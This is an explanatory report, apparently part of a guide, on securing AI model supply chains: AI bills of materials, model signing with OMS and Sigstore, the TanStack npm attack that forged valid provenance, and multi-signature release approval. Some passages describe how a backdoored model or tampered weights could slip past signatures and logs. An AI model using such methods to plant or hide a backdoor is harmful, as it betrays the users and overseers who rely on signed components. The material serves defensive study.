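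The AI Act covers more of the relevant information but doesn't require an AI bill of materials. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, identifies this overlap in Articles 11 and 13 and Annex IV, which apply to providers of high-risk AI systems. Annex IV requires technical documentation on the system's architecture, software components, training methods, datasets, data provenance and testing (Friedman and Leiserson, *Driving AI Transparency*, 2026). A provider could draw much of this from a good AI bill of materials, but it could also write an ordinary document that isn't machine-readable.

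These duties are not yet in force. In July 2026, *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amendment had moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems whose use makes them high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. A support assistant that issues refunds would probably not count as high-risk, so neither date is likely to affect the shop.

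### What US buyers ask for

In the United States, the requirement depends on the buyer and the product. An executive order of May 2021 directed the Commerce Department to publish the minimum elements of an SBOM, and the White House budget office later told agencies to collect security attestations from their software suppliers and, where appropriate, SBOMs. Morgan Lewis reports that in January 2026 the office stopped requiring the attestations and left each agency to decide according to risk. The 2021 order is still in effect. A supplier may therefore have to provide a bill to one agency but not to another.

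Medical devices are the clearest exception. Since March 2023, a company seeking approval for a "cyber device" has had to give the Food and Drug Administration an SBOM that covers commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. The agency has indicated that it may refuse to accept an application if the bill is deficient. An AI product in such a device falls under the same rule, but under the statute the bill need only list software components.

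The US Commerce Department proposed a similar requirement for connected cars but dropped it after companies objected that the information was sensitive. The proposed rule, which covered technology linked to China or Russia, would have made importers and manufacturers file a software or hardware bill of materials every year. The final rule, which took effect in March 2025, instead requires them to certify that they have checked their supply chains and to keep supporting documents, which may include a bill of materials, in case the department asks for them.

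Morgan Lewis describes no US rule that requires a bill of materials for models and datasets. The firm expects the G7 list to spread through contracts, procurement rules and insurance questionnaires, as other voluntary guidance has. That is a reasonable guess, but the firm sells compliance advice and so has some interest in making it.

### What contracts add

A buyer can require records of an AI system's components and updates by contract, without waiting for a law. *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, written for manufacturers by another law firm, Foley, starts with a factory whose AI inspection tool begins to miss defects after the vendor updates its model. The cause could be corrupted training data, a compromised file, a vulnerable library or an ordinary decline in accuracy. Unless the contract required those records, the factory may never find out which.

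Foley recommends that the contract specify what the bill must contain and require the vendor to update it after it retrains the model, changes a dataset or switches a component. The vendor should also give notice of material changes before they reach production. Advance notice would be more useful to the shop than the bill itself, because the shop would have time to test a new model before customers used it.

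Other clauses would require the vendor to warrant that the bill is materially accurate and complete, report compromised components, and submit to an audit if wrong information contributed to a failure. The vendor would also have to pass these duties on to its own suppliers, such as labelling companies and the developers of the models it builds on. If the vendor won't disclose some details directly, the contract can provide for a third-party review or for escrow, in which an independent party holds the information and releases it under agreed conditions.

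A warranty mainly gives the buyer a claim for damages. It may make a vendor more careful, but it can't prevent a false entry that the vendor doesn't know about, such as one written by a dishonest employee. Foley warns that a vendor's own statements may not be enough for serious litigation or a forensic investigation. Contracts also give little protection to companies that download models for free. The licence for an open-weight model typically disclaims all warranties, so the shop has nobody to hold responsible for the description of its general model.

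### Why suppliers and buyers hold back

Allan Friedman, who previously led the US government's work on SBOMs, first at the Commerce Department and then at CISA, wrote a June 2026 analysis with Leiserson for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. They argue that the main obstacle is the lack of agreement on what an AI bill of materials must contain. The CycloneDX and SPDX formats can record a great deal, and governments have set broad goals, but little connects the formats to those goals.

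Each side therefore has a reason to wait. A supplier that starts now may spend money on information that no customer wants, or have to rearrange the same facts for every customer. A buyer that asks for "an AI bill of materials" may not know what to specify, and bills in different layouts are hard to search together. Toolmakers don't know which features to build. A government could end the wait by requiring bills immediately, but Friedman and Leiserson think a premature requirement would produce incompatible bills and lead the industry to oppose the idea altogether.

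Secrecy would remain a problem even with an agreed list. Many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and model lineage as trade secrets, so this information is often missing for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson would keep those fields in the list and have suppliers state explicitly what is missing. They hope that these visible gaps, together with pressure from customers, will gradually lead developers to disclose more. That seems optimistic while buyers have few comparable models to switch to, but a field marked as missing is still more useful to an investigator than one left out of the list.

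They think the G7 list hasn't settled the matter. They argue that because its "minimum" elements are voluntary, it doesn't set a baseline that suppliers must meet, and they criticize the working group for not consulting broadly on the list. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, Friedman said he "liked a lot" of the seven clusters but that many are "hard to measure or even hard to define in a specific, cross-organization fashion".

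Entries for the security controls element, for example, are hard to compare. One supplier might write "role-based access" and another might attach forty pages of policy, and a buyer couldn't tell from the entries which company was more secure. Even two honest suppliers with identical systems could give different answers. A file's digest doesn't have this problem, because anyone who computes it from the same file gets the same value.

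The criticism is strongest when a buyer wants to compare suppliers or write an enforceable contract. It is weaker inside one company, which can define "security controls" for itself, use that definition in all its bills, and get some value from the entry even if no other company could interpret it.

Friedman and Leiserson propose a shorter starting list. It covers the name, version, supplier, licence and digest (or equivalent) of each model and dataset. They consider a dataset's origin, lineage and processing history important but still too hard to standardise. Leaving these out makes the list more practical but less useful for the shop's problem, because a contractor's labelling is part of the processing history.

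The memo proposes introducing the requirement in stages. At first, a supplier would only have to keep an internal inventory of its components and answer questions about it. The payment card industry already requires a similar inventory for software. The supplier could use any format, and the buyer would have to trust that the inventory existed, with the law on false claims as the main deterrent to lying. Meanwhile, a group of suppliers, buyers and researchers would agree on the minimum contents of the bill of materials that suppliers would eventually hand over. The memo's model legislation allows 540 days to finalise that document and another 180 to put it into procurement rules, so federal contracts might not require an AI bill of materials until almost two years after the law passed.

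### Bills in actual use

There is some evidence that companies have started making AI bills of materials. Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep them internally, partly because it considers them good practice and possibly because it expects the government to ask for them. They also report that a growing number of security companies sell tools for producing these bills. They don't name the contractors, and a sale doesn't show that the customer uses the tool.

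Demand from buyers still seems weak. SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), an opinion piece in favour of these bills, describes buyers requesting them from vendors as something that would happen "in a perfect world". Even ordinary software bills are less familiar than their place in regulation suggests. Vandendriessche and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Stalnaker and others in which only about half of the respondents knew what an SBOM was.

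Researchers generated the 97,940 Hugging Face bills for a study, without the publishers' involvement, so they don't count as adoption. Public accounts of a company using an AI bill of materials to trace a real incident are hard to find. For now, the claim that these bills speed up an investigation rests mostly on experience with ordinary software and on hypothetical cases such as the shop's mislabelled chats.

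## How a model and the claims about it are signed

The online shop's bill gives a digest for its general model, but the digest alone can't show whether the developer released that file or somebody replaced it on the public site before the shop downloaded it. The developer's signature can show this. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released the first stable version of a free library for signing models, which it built with Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues published the library's signature format as a standard that June in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025).

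### From a folder of files to one signature

A model usually arrives as a folder, with the weights in one or more large files next to a configuration, a tokenizer and some documentation. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes how the library handles such a folder:

1. It computes a digest of every file.
2. It writes each file's path and digest into a list, the manifest. The list has a fixed order and layout, so the same files always produce the same manifest.
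3. It signs the manifest with the signer's private key, so one signature covers the whole folder.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the information for checking them in one separate file, and leaves the model's own files as they were.
5. Before loading the model, the recipient's software checks the signature, computes the digests again and compares them with the manifest.

The signature goes in a separate file because CoSAI didn't want to adapt the many existing model formats, and each new one that appears, to hold a signature. CoSAI wants recipients to verify a model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. The second check detects changes made to the files in the recipient's own storage after the first check.

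Signing each file separately would be simpler, but it would let an attacker mix files from different releases. The weights from version 2.1 and the tokenizer from version 2.0 would each have a valid signature, although the developer never meant anyone to use them together. Packing everything into one file and signing it would prevent this, but a recipient who needs only part of the model would have to download and check all of it, and the developer would have to process the whole package again after changing one line of the configuration.

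### Hashing large models

SHA-256 works through a file from beginning to end, so extra processor cores don't speed up the hashing of a single file, but they can hash several files at once. Red Hat notes that Hugging Face recommends splitting weights into files of around 20 gigabytes, which would make 25 files for a 500-gigabyte model. If each core handles one gigabyte per second, 25 cores would cut the time from over eight minutes to about 20 seconds. The storage would have to supply 25 gigabytes per second to keep up, so disk speed may well be the limit in practice.

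For extremely large models, CoSAI suggests hashing portions of each file separately. The signer and the recipient have to split each file at the same points, because different portions give different digests. These digests won't match an ordinary digest of the whole file, which is probably what the shop's bill of materials lists. The shop should record both kinds of digest, or its investigators won't be able to match the bill to the signature.

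The library can also compute a digest of the list of digests. This root digest identifies the whole folder with one short value, which a bill or an approval can use to refer to the model.

### Changed, added and missing files

Red Hat's worked example uses a small Granite model from IBM. Verification succeeds on the untouched model folder. After the user deletes the configuration file, verification fails with a signature mismatch, even though every remaining file is unchanged. If someone changes a file, its new digest won't match the manifest, and an attacker who edits the manifest to match will invalidate the signature.

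If someone adds a file to a signed model, everything in the manifest still matches, so the verifier also has to look for files that the manifest doesn't list. This matters because some loading tools run Python code they find in the model's folder. CoSAI suggests that model hubs could reject uploads with unlisted files. CoSAI also lets recipients check only the files they use, for example when a hub offers the same weights in safetensors and pickle format. A recipient who does this should make sure the loading software can't open the unchecked files.

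A signature can't protect a file that the signer left out. If the shop signs its general model and keeps the adapter in a different folder, someone can replace the adapter without invalidating the model's signature. The shop needs either a second signature on the adapter or one signed manifest that covers both. A single OMS manifest can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets.

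### The in-toto statement and its envelope

The library stores the manifest as an in-toto statement, a format that can also hold test results, training records and approvals. A statement has a subject, which is the component and its digest, then a predicate type, which identifies the kind of claim, and finally the predicate, which is the claim itself. A test result for the shop's adapter might look like this, with fictitious values and with short names in place of the web addresses that in-toto uses for types:

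```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto-statement-v1",
  "subject": [
    {
      "name": "support-adapter-5",
      "digest": { "sha256": "c813..." }
    }
  ],
  "predicateType": "refund-test-result-v1",
  "predicate": {
    "testSetDigest": "e25a...",
    "questions": 500,
    "correct": 481
  }
}
```

The predicate type stops a program from confusing one kind of claim with another. According to the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*, the library gives its signatures their own predicate type and lists the files' paths and digests as subjects. A deployment gate that requires a test result can therefore distinguish one from a model signature.

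The library puts the statement and its signature in a Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE), which can hold several signatures, so several people can sign the same statement. Each signature covers the statement but not the other signatures. A second approver can therefore sign later, but someone could also remove a signature without invalidating the rest, so the recipient has to know how many to expect.

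OMS puts the envelope inside a Sigstore bundle, which also holds the certificate or public key for checking the signature. The bundle format allows only one signature per envelope. If the shop wants two people to sign a model with this library, it will have two bundles and need its own software to check that both cover the same files.

### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

Traditionally, a signer creates a key pair once and uses it for years. If a thief copies the private key, the company has to notice and then persuade everyone to stop trusting the matching public key. SolarWinds is a poor example of leaked keys, although CoSAI cites it as one, because SolarWinds signed the altered Orion software itself and the attackers didn't need to steal the key. The library can also use keys stored in hardware that prevents copying, although someone with access to the device may still be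 able to sign with it.

Google recommends Sigstore, a set of free signing tools and public services, as the default for models. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as one on GitHub, and the software creates a new key pair. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, then issues a certificate that ties the public key to that account and expires after about ten minutes. The software signs the manifest, records the signing in a public log and discards the private key. Sigstore's developers call this "keyless" signing, although it uses a short-lived key.

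A recipient can still verify the signature years later, because the log shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid. The recipient also has to specify whose signature to accept. In Red Hat's example, the verification command includes the signer's email address and the service that confirmed it. A company that accepted any valid Sigstore signature would also accept an attacker's, since anyone with an account can get a certificate.

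Short-lived certificates mostly solve the problem of stolen keys, but they make the signer's account a more attractive target for attackers. Someone who takes over the account of the shop's AI lead can request a new certificate and sign as her. An automated build can also have an identity. Its certificate then identifies the build process instead of a person, and anyone who controls a running build may be able to sign with its identity.

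### What a public log reveals

Sigstore's log, Rekor, only accepts additions. Its operator can't quietly delete or rewrite an entry, because outsiders can check that each new state of the log still contains everything in the old one. The shop can search the log for signatures under its own accounts. If an entry appears under the AI lead's name while she is on a flight, somebody else has probably used her account. The log doesn't block that signature, so the shop will catch the misuse only if someone monitors the log.

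A log also makes it harder to give one customer a special version of a model. An insider at the developer could send a version with a backdoor to one bank and the clean version to everyone else, and sign both correctly. Both signatures have to appear in the log, so the bank can find out that a second version exists, but it has to check the log and then ask the developer why. Google's claim that the public log makes such "split-view attacks" impossible is therefore too strong.

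Anyone can see in a public log who signed something and when. A company may not want to publish its employees' email addresses or give competitors hints about its release dates. OMS also works with a private Sigstore service and a private log. But outsiders can't search a private log, and if the company's own administrators run it, they may be able to replace the entire log.

### The claimant model

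CoSAI advises deciding whose claims to trust before believing them. This advice comes from what it calls the claimant model, which treats every signed statement as a claim by a particular party. This approach is less ambitious than trying to prove that an AI model is safe, and it works without a central authority that everyone trusts.

The shop might have four claims about its adapter:

| Claim about adapter 5 | Claimant | How someone could expose a false claim |
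|---|---|---|
| It consists of files with these digests | AI team | Compute the digests again |
| Its training data was dataset 3 | Training platform | Compare the platform's logs; the weights won't show it |
| It answered 481 of 500 test questions correctly | Test team | Run the test again |
| It is acceptable for production | Reviewer | Ask what the reviewer looked at |

The claims get harder to check further down the table, except for the one about training data, which may be the hardest of all. The shop should therefore care more about who makes the training data claim. It could accept test results from any of its engineers, because another engineer can repeat the test, but accept training records only from the platform.

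A hub such as Hugging Face can check the developer's claims and add its own as separate attestations, for example that it scanned the files for malicious code. It can't change the weights without invalidating the developer's signature. Signing eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor only if recipients insist on a signature. CoSAI concludes that signing eliminates this risk completely, but a malicious hub could change the weights and delete the signature, and a recipient who accepts unsigned models wouldn't notice.

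Anyone who fine-tunes a model becomes a producer and has to sign the new weights, though their claim can refer to the original developer's claim.

### What one valid signature leaves open

In its case for model signing, Google assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure, because a signature can't expose changes made before signing. CoSAI adds that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A signer can attach claims about these, but even true claims can mislead. For example, the adapter's score of 481 would be misleading if the test questions came from dataset 3 and used the contractor's labels.

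A signature also stays valid when a component turns out to be unsafe. Adapter 4 may have a flaw that the AI team fixed in adapter 5, but adapter 4's files haven't changed, so an insider could put it back into production and it would pass verification. The shop needs a separate rule about which signed versions it still accepts.

The signature also doesn't show whether the signer had the authority to approve the component or whether anyone else agreed. One person, or someone with access to that person's account, can produce a valid signature alone.

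### Malicious packages with valid provenance

SLSA defines a widely used format for build provenance, a signed record of how a build platform produced a piece of software. The record identifies the source repository, the build instructions (or workflow) and the run. SLSA Build Level 1 requires the record to exist. Level 2 also requires that a hosted platform run the build and that the recipient can verify where the record came from. Level 3 also requires the platform to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing credentials out of reach of the build steps.

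In May 2026 attackers published malicious software with valid provenance. Their targets included TanStack, a family of open-source web application libraries distributed through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. According to OSV's security advisory *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages appeared within about six minutes on 11 May. Installing one ran a program that stole passwords and keys, then used them to publish infected versions of other packages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* (2026) reports that one of the TanStack packages had more than 12 million downloads a week.

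The claim that these packages had Build Level 3 provenance comes from *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026), a report by StepSecurity, the security company that discovered the attack. Kurmi reproduces one package's provenance record, which lists TanStack's real repository, main branch and usual release workflow, and a run on GitHub's own machines. Kurmi calls the malware the first documented npm worm (a program that spreads by itself) to produce malicious packages with valid attestations.

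All of those details were true, and a genuine change to the main branch had started the run. But the attackers had planted code in a cache that the build shared with less trusted builds. When that code ran in the release workflow, it took the token that proved the workflow's identity, so the attackers didn't need to alter the workflow or steal TanStack's npm password. In the run that Kurmi examined, the tests failed and the workflow skipped its publishing step, but the malicious code published the packages directly. The provenance record doesn't list what else was running in the build.

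SLSA (2026) agrees that the attestations were cryptographically valid but disputes the level. It says that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2 and that the attack exploited the lack of the isolation Level 3 requires. SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but its account is supported by the fact that the attackers needed both a shared cache and access to the signing identity. The correction matters when choosing a build system, because "Level 3 failed" would suggest that stronger isolation is pointless. Projects on GitHub can get that isolation by moving the build and attestation into a separate reusable workflow, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy*.

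The case also weakens one of CoSAI's arguments for signing. CoSAI expects that attackers who want to hide their involvement must compromise several parties, such as the build system and the issuer of signing certificates. The TanStack attackers needed to compromise only the build system. Sigstore's certificate authority worked as designed and issued a certificate to what appeared to be the release workflow.

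Other evidence would have shown that the packages were infected. Kurmi compared a clean version of one package with an infected one and found that the infected version had 124 files instead of 101 and was 3.7 times as large. GitHub published the advisory less than five hours after the last malicious version appeared, so a company that waited even a day before installing new versions would have avoided the malicious ones.

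Companies that didn't wait could suffer harm. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, traced its breach to the TanStack attack in its *post incident review for tanstack npm supply chain ransom incident*. The security company Mandiant investigated and found no evidence that the attackers had tampered with the code Grafana Labs delivers to users. Kurmi's list of compromised packages also includes AI software, such as libraries for connecting to Mistral AI's models and guardrails-ai, a tool for checking what language models produce.

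Similar attacks have continued. In August, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten more malicious npm versions, all with valid provenance. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) described another compromised package with valid provenance in September. Adebayo's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (2026) reported that a flaw in npm's identity-based publishing system also left more than 1,500 packages open to attack.

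Provenance still stops a common kind of attack, because an impostor who publishes a package under a similar name can't produce a record that points to the genuine repository. But the same failure could happen to a model if someone planted code in the platform that trains it.

### Which publishers sign their models

NVIDIA has gone furthest among the big model hubs in signing models. CoSAI reports that every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC Catalog since March 2025 has an OMS signature. HiddenLayer, which helped write the specification, says that Google's Kaggle is also adopting the format, but doesn't say how many Kaggle models are signed. IBM announced in October 2025 that it signs its open-weight Granite 4.0 models.

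It is hard to find evidence that Hugging Face signs models with OMS or verifies OMS signatures when developers upload models. This is a large gap because many companies get their models there. Figures on how many recipients check signatures are also hard to find, and signatures offer no protection unless someone checks them.

Today's signatures also cover less than CoSAI hopes for. CoSAI describes three stages of maturity. At the first, signatures show only who signed a model and that its files are intact. At the second, signatures link each model to the ones it came from. At the third, recipients get detailed signed records they can check automatically against a policy. When OMS came out, its field for extra information such as training data was not yet supported, and in September 2025 CoSAI still listed signed provenance as a goal for future releases of the library. A buyer can therefore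 treat a typical model signature as evidence of who published the files, but needs other evidence of how the publisher trained them.

If the developer of the shop's general model doesn't sign it, the shop can sign its own copy on arrival, as Red Hat does with the Granite model in its example. That signature would cover only what happens to the file after the download.

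## How requiring several signatures limits one insider

If one employee can sign the shop's copy of the general model, so can anyone who takes over that employee's account. An m-of-n threshold requires more than one signature. The shop chooses n approvers, and its deployment gate admits a version only when at least m of them have signed an approval of that exact digest. Suppose the approvers are the AI lead, the security lead and the payments lead, under a 2-of-3 rule. Someone who steals the AI lead's key can still sign in her name, but the gate rejects the version because it has only one approval.

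The protection depends on the approvers failing separately. If all three keys are on one laptop, a thief only has to steal the laptop.

### Separate signatures, required roles and key shares

The simplest arrangement is several ordinary signatures on the same digest. Each approver has a key pair, and the gate checks every signature against a list of authorised public keys. Approvers can sign on different days without coordinating, whether their signatures are stored in one envelope or in separate files. An investigator can later see which keys approved the adapter.

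Counting signatures alone does not ensure that the approvers have different expertise. If the shop authorises two people each from the AI, security and payments teams and requires any two signatures, both can come from the AI team. A stricter rule requires one signature from each required role, such as AI and security. The record then shows who signed and in what capacity. However, if a role has only one member, nobody can sign for it when that person is away.

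In a threshold signature, by contrast, the n approvers hold shares of one private key, and any m of them can jointly produce one signature. For a 2-of-3 rule, the private key can be pictured as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Each approver gets a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a single point is consistent with every possible key. A higher threshold uses a polynomial curve of degree m − 1, which takes m points to determine. In FROST, a scheme that the Internet Research Task Force published in 2024, the approvers compute the signature from their shares without assembling the key.

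The result looks like one person's signature, and anyone can check it with one public key. It shows that at least m shareholders took part but not which ones. That suits a supplier that wants to keep the names of its release staff from customers, but it is unhelpful when the shop needs those names after sabotage. The shop would need a separate log of who took part, and whoever runs the log might be able to change it.

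If one administrator generates the key and hands out the key shares, that administrator has held the whole key and may have kept a copy. The approvers can avoid this by generating their shares jointly. When an approver leaves, the others need new shares, and m people who kept their old ones could still sign. With ordinary signatures, the shop just deletes the departing approver's key from the list. For internal approvals, ordinary signatures from required roles therefore seem better.

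### Thresholds in The Update Framework and in-toto

The Update Framework, or TUF, is a specification for delivering software updates securely. A signed file called the root metadata lists the authorised keys and the threshold for each role. The "targets" role vouches for the files that users may install. The shop's entry for it might look like this, with short names in place of the long identifiers that TUF derives from the keys:

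```json
"targets": {
  "keyids": ["ai-lead", "security-lead", "payments-lead"],
  "threshold": 2
}
```

The file lists each signature next to the identifier of the key that made it. The verifying software must count at most one signature per key, or an approver could meet the threshold by signing twice. But because the software counts keys rather than people, the AI lead can approve a release alone if the shop lists her everyday key and her backup key as separate entries.

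TUF also protects the list of approvers. A new version of the root metadata needs signatures from a threshold of the old root keys and a threshold of the new ones. Under a 2-of-3 rule for the root role, one insider can't replace the other two approvers with accomplices.

A company can easily lose this protection through its settings. Foundries.io, which sells software for managing connected devices, documents its defaults in *fioctl keys tuf updates set-threshold*. Production files need two signatures by default, but the root metadata needs only one. The holder of one root key could therefore sign a new root that lists two production keys of their own, then use both to approve a release. The root threshold stays at one until someone raises it, which takes one command.

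Delegation can cause a similar problem. The targets role can let the product team approve prompts under a 2-of-4 rule, but it keeps its own authority over those files. If the targets role needs only one signature, the product team's stricter rule doesn't restrain whoever holds a targets key. TUF also forbids automated signing keys for any role that users ultimately trust for the files they install. A build server's signature should therefore never be enough to release an adapter.

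Version 1.0 of the in-toto specification (2023) sets thresholds for the steps of production. A signed file called the layout lists the steps, the keys that may sign for each one and the number of signed records each needs. The official documentation, *Metadata Model*, defines a step's threshold as the minimum number of distinct "functionaries", the people or programs that carry out the step. If the threshold is two, two functionaries must each do the work and report the same results. Two build machines that produce different digests from the same source would fail this check. Such a comparison could have exposed the altered Orion software.

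A layout can also require signatures from particular roles. The shop would define a security review that only the security team's keys can sign and a payments review that only the payments team's keys can sign. The release fails if either record is missing.

However, a signed record of a review shows only that someone performed that step on files with certain digests. By default, in-toto's verification ignores the step's other output, including the exit code a test program returns when a test fails. Unless the shop adds its own check, a signed record of a failed test could count towards a release. The shop may also have to write its own policy. *Harnessing in-toto attestations for security and compliance with next gen policies* (Melara and Kuppusamy, 2025) explains that in-toto's earlier policies were incompatible with its newer attestation formats and that a replacement was still in progress.

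### Two-party review in SLSA

SLSA version 1.2 applies a two-person rule to source code. At Level 4, the highest level, its *Source* specification requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch, such as the one a company builds its releases from. A change submitted by a trusted person needs review by one other trusted person, while a change from anyone else needs review by two.

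The author therefore counts as one of the two, so a trusted engineer who writes a malicious line needs only one colleague to approve it. The rule still prevents anyone from acting alone, but a company that wants two reviews of each change has to involve three people.

Reviewers have to approve the final revision, so they must also check any edits the author makes during the review. Approval applies only to the context in which it was given, so moving reviewed code from a test branch to the production branch generally needs a new review. The review system must show clearly what accepting a change will do, and for plain text it must display the differences in readable form. For other files, such as adapters, SLSA only recommends a readable presentation.

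SLSA lets a company give a "trusted robot" a permanent exemption, for instance to merge routine dependency updates. No one person should be able to change the robot's identity or code. But an attacker who publishes a malicious version of a library may not need to tamper with the robot, because it will fetch that version automatically.

The requirements also cover only the source repository. It usually includes the training code and can include the system prompt, but large weights files are often stored elsewhere, so the shop needs an equivalent rule for the digests of those files.

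### Stolen keys, missed problems and absences

The effect of a threshold is easy to calculate once the inputs are fixed. The inputs here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a company like the shop. If an attacker compromises each key independently with probability p, the chance of holding at least m of n keys is:

$$P = \sum_{i=m}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of obtaining each of three signing keys, independently of the others. Under a 1-of-3 rule, the attacker has enough keys with probability 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the probability is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. Requiring a second signature therefore reduces the risk by a factor of about a hundred.

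Suppose one administrator can reset all three accounts and has a probability q = 0.1% of turning malicious or being hacked. The total risk becomes q + (1 − q)P, which is about 0.13% under 2-of-3. More than three quarters of that comes from the administrator. Moving to 3-of-3 would lower the total only to 0.10%, so the shop would reduce the risk more by splitting the administrator's powers than by requiring a third signature.

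Suppose the AI lead wants to release a compromised adapter and signs it herself. Each of the other two approvers has a probability r = 30% of missing the problem. Under 2-of-3 she needs one more signature, so she asks one colleague and, if he refuses, the other. She succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − r)², or 51%. Under 3-of-3 both colleagues have to miss the problem, so she succeeds with probability r², or 9%. The 2-of-3 rule protects very well against stolen keys, but rather poorly against an insider who can ask a second colleague after the first refuses.

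Higher thresholds make it harder to release anything. If each approver is absent 10% of the time, the same formula with p = 0.9 gives the chance that enough of them are present. It is 97.2% for 2-of-3 and 72.9% for 3-of-3. Larger groups change the trade-off:

| Rule | Attacker holds enough keys | One malicious approver succeeds by asking the others in turn | Enough approvers are present |
|---|---|---|---|
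| 1-of-3 | 2.97% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.03% | 51% | 97.2% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.0001% | 9% | 72.9% |
| 2-of-5 | 0.10% | 76% | 99.95% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.001% | 35% | 99.1% |

Adding approvers without raising the threshold weakens the rule, because an insider has more keys to steal and more colleagues who might agree to sign. A 3-of-5 rule does better than 2-of-3 in every column, but the organization has to find two more competent people and get three signatures for every release.

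Unlike an absent approver, a lost key doesn't come back, and Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* describes losing a private key as more likely than leaking it. This makes 3-of-3 a dangerous choice for TUF's root role. A threshold of the old keys must sign any new root, so if the shop lost one key, it could never sign a replacement. It would have to install a new root on every machine by some other route.

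### Choosing and counting approvers

The gate shouldn't count the author's signature as a review, so it has to identify the author. For an adapter, the author is whoever started the training run, and the run's provenance should record that person. A rule of two signatures then means that two people other than the author have reviewed the component.

Approvals should name the digest of the final file. If the build system converts the weights to lower precision after the reviewers sign, the digest changes and their approvals no longer apply. The reviewers should sign the converted file, or the organization needs separate evidence that connects it to the file they approved. The approval should also name the system that will use the component and the digest of that system's access record, because an adapter that is harmless in the staff search tool may be unacceptable in an assistant that can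 issue refunds.

A single objection should block the release. Under 2-of-3, the AI lead had a 51% chance of success because she could ignore a refusal and ask someone else. If the first refusal stops her, her chance falls to 30%. It falls further if the third approver gets a day to object before deployment. If that approver is present 90% of the time and, when present, misses the problem 30% of the time, the lead's chance is 0.3 × (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1), or about 11%. That is close to the 9% under 3-of-3, and the release can still go ahead when one person is away. However, if she waits until the third approver is on holiday, her chance returns to 30%.

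A signature count can't record a refusal, so in a TUF file, an approver who refused looks the same as one who was never asked. The shop could store objections as signed statements, but deleting a statement would then lift the block. A safer gate would require a record from the review system that lists everyone asked and each person's answer. Neither the author nor the author's manager should be able to close an objection. Objections will sometimes hold up an urgent fix, which is one reason companies keep an emergency override.

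Approvers should also differ in role, device and reporting line. People in different roles notice different problems. For example, a payments engineer is more likely than a second AI engineer to ask why an adapter needs to issue refunds. If one administrator manages all the machines the approvers sign on, that administrator could compromise every signature. If the approvers all report to one director, that director could pressure them all to sign without stealing any keys.

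### Collusion and pressure from managers

The in-toto specification explicitly assumes that no two developers will collude or be deceived into jointly introducing a vulnerability. The assumption about deception matters more in practice, because an insider would probably rather fool a colleague than recruit one.

Recruiting a colleague is risky because the insider has to describe the plan to somebody who may report it, and because both signatures will identify their owners if the sabotage is discovered. Using a fake colleague avoids both risks, and the XZ Utils attackers showed that a patient group can build a convincing false identity over years. A company that meets its employees in person is less exposed to this than a volunteer project.

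Choosing reviewers at random can make collusion harder. Suppose eight people could review an author's change and one of them is an accomplice. If the author picks the reviewer, the accomplice can sign every time. If the shop draws the reviewer at random, the accomplice has a 12.5% chance of being chosen. If the author can reject two draws and ask for a third, that chance rises to 37.5%. The shop should log each request for another reviewer and ask for a reason. NIST's advice to rotate the duty works in a similar way.

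Pressure from a manager is harder to detect, because a reluctant signature is as valid as a willing one. A reviewer may well sign if the person who will decide on his promotion tells him that the launch is in an hour. No one seems to have measured well how often this happens with software releases. A reviewer in another department has less to fear from that manager, and if one objection is enough to block a release, he has a rule to cite if he refuses. Key shares might also protect him a little, since the finished signature doesn't reveal who declined to take part, though in a group of three the manager could probably work it out. These measures don't restrain a chief executive who can replace the approvers.

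### Routine approval

The 30% miss rate applies only to reviewers who actually examine the change. Some of the best available evidence on whether they do comes from Anthropic, which sells an AI code reviewer and uses it internally. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 16% of proposed changes to the company's code received substantive review comments before it adopted the tool, and 54% do with it. Customers also told Anthropic that reviewers skim many changes instead of reading them closely.

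The 16% figure doesn't mean that reviewers ignored the other 84% of changes, since many changes are small and correct and a careful reviewer has nothing to add. But according to InfoQ (2026), the tool produced findings on 31% of changes under 50 lines and 84% of those over 1,000 lines, averaging 7.5 issues in the large ones. Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. If that is even roughly right, human reviewers had been missing many problems. However, the figures come from the seller, and engineers may not mark every wrong finding. The figures also concern ordinary defects, which nobody was trying to hide.

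A high volume of changes makes the problem worse. Anthropic reports that code output per engineer grew by 200% in a year and that review became a bottleneck. An approver who has signed forty harmless versions in a week has little reason to expect the next one to be different.

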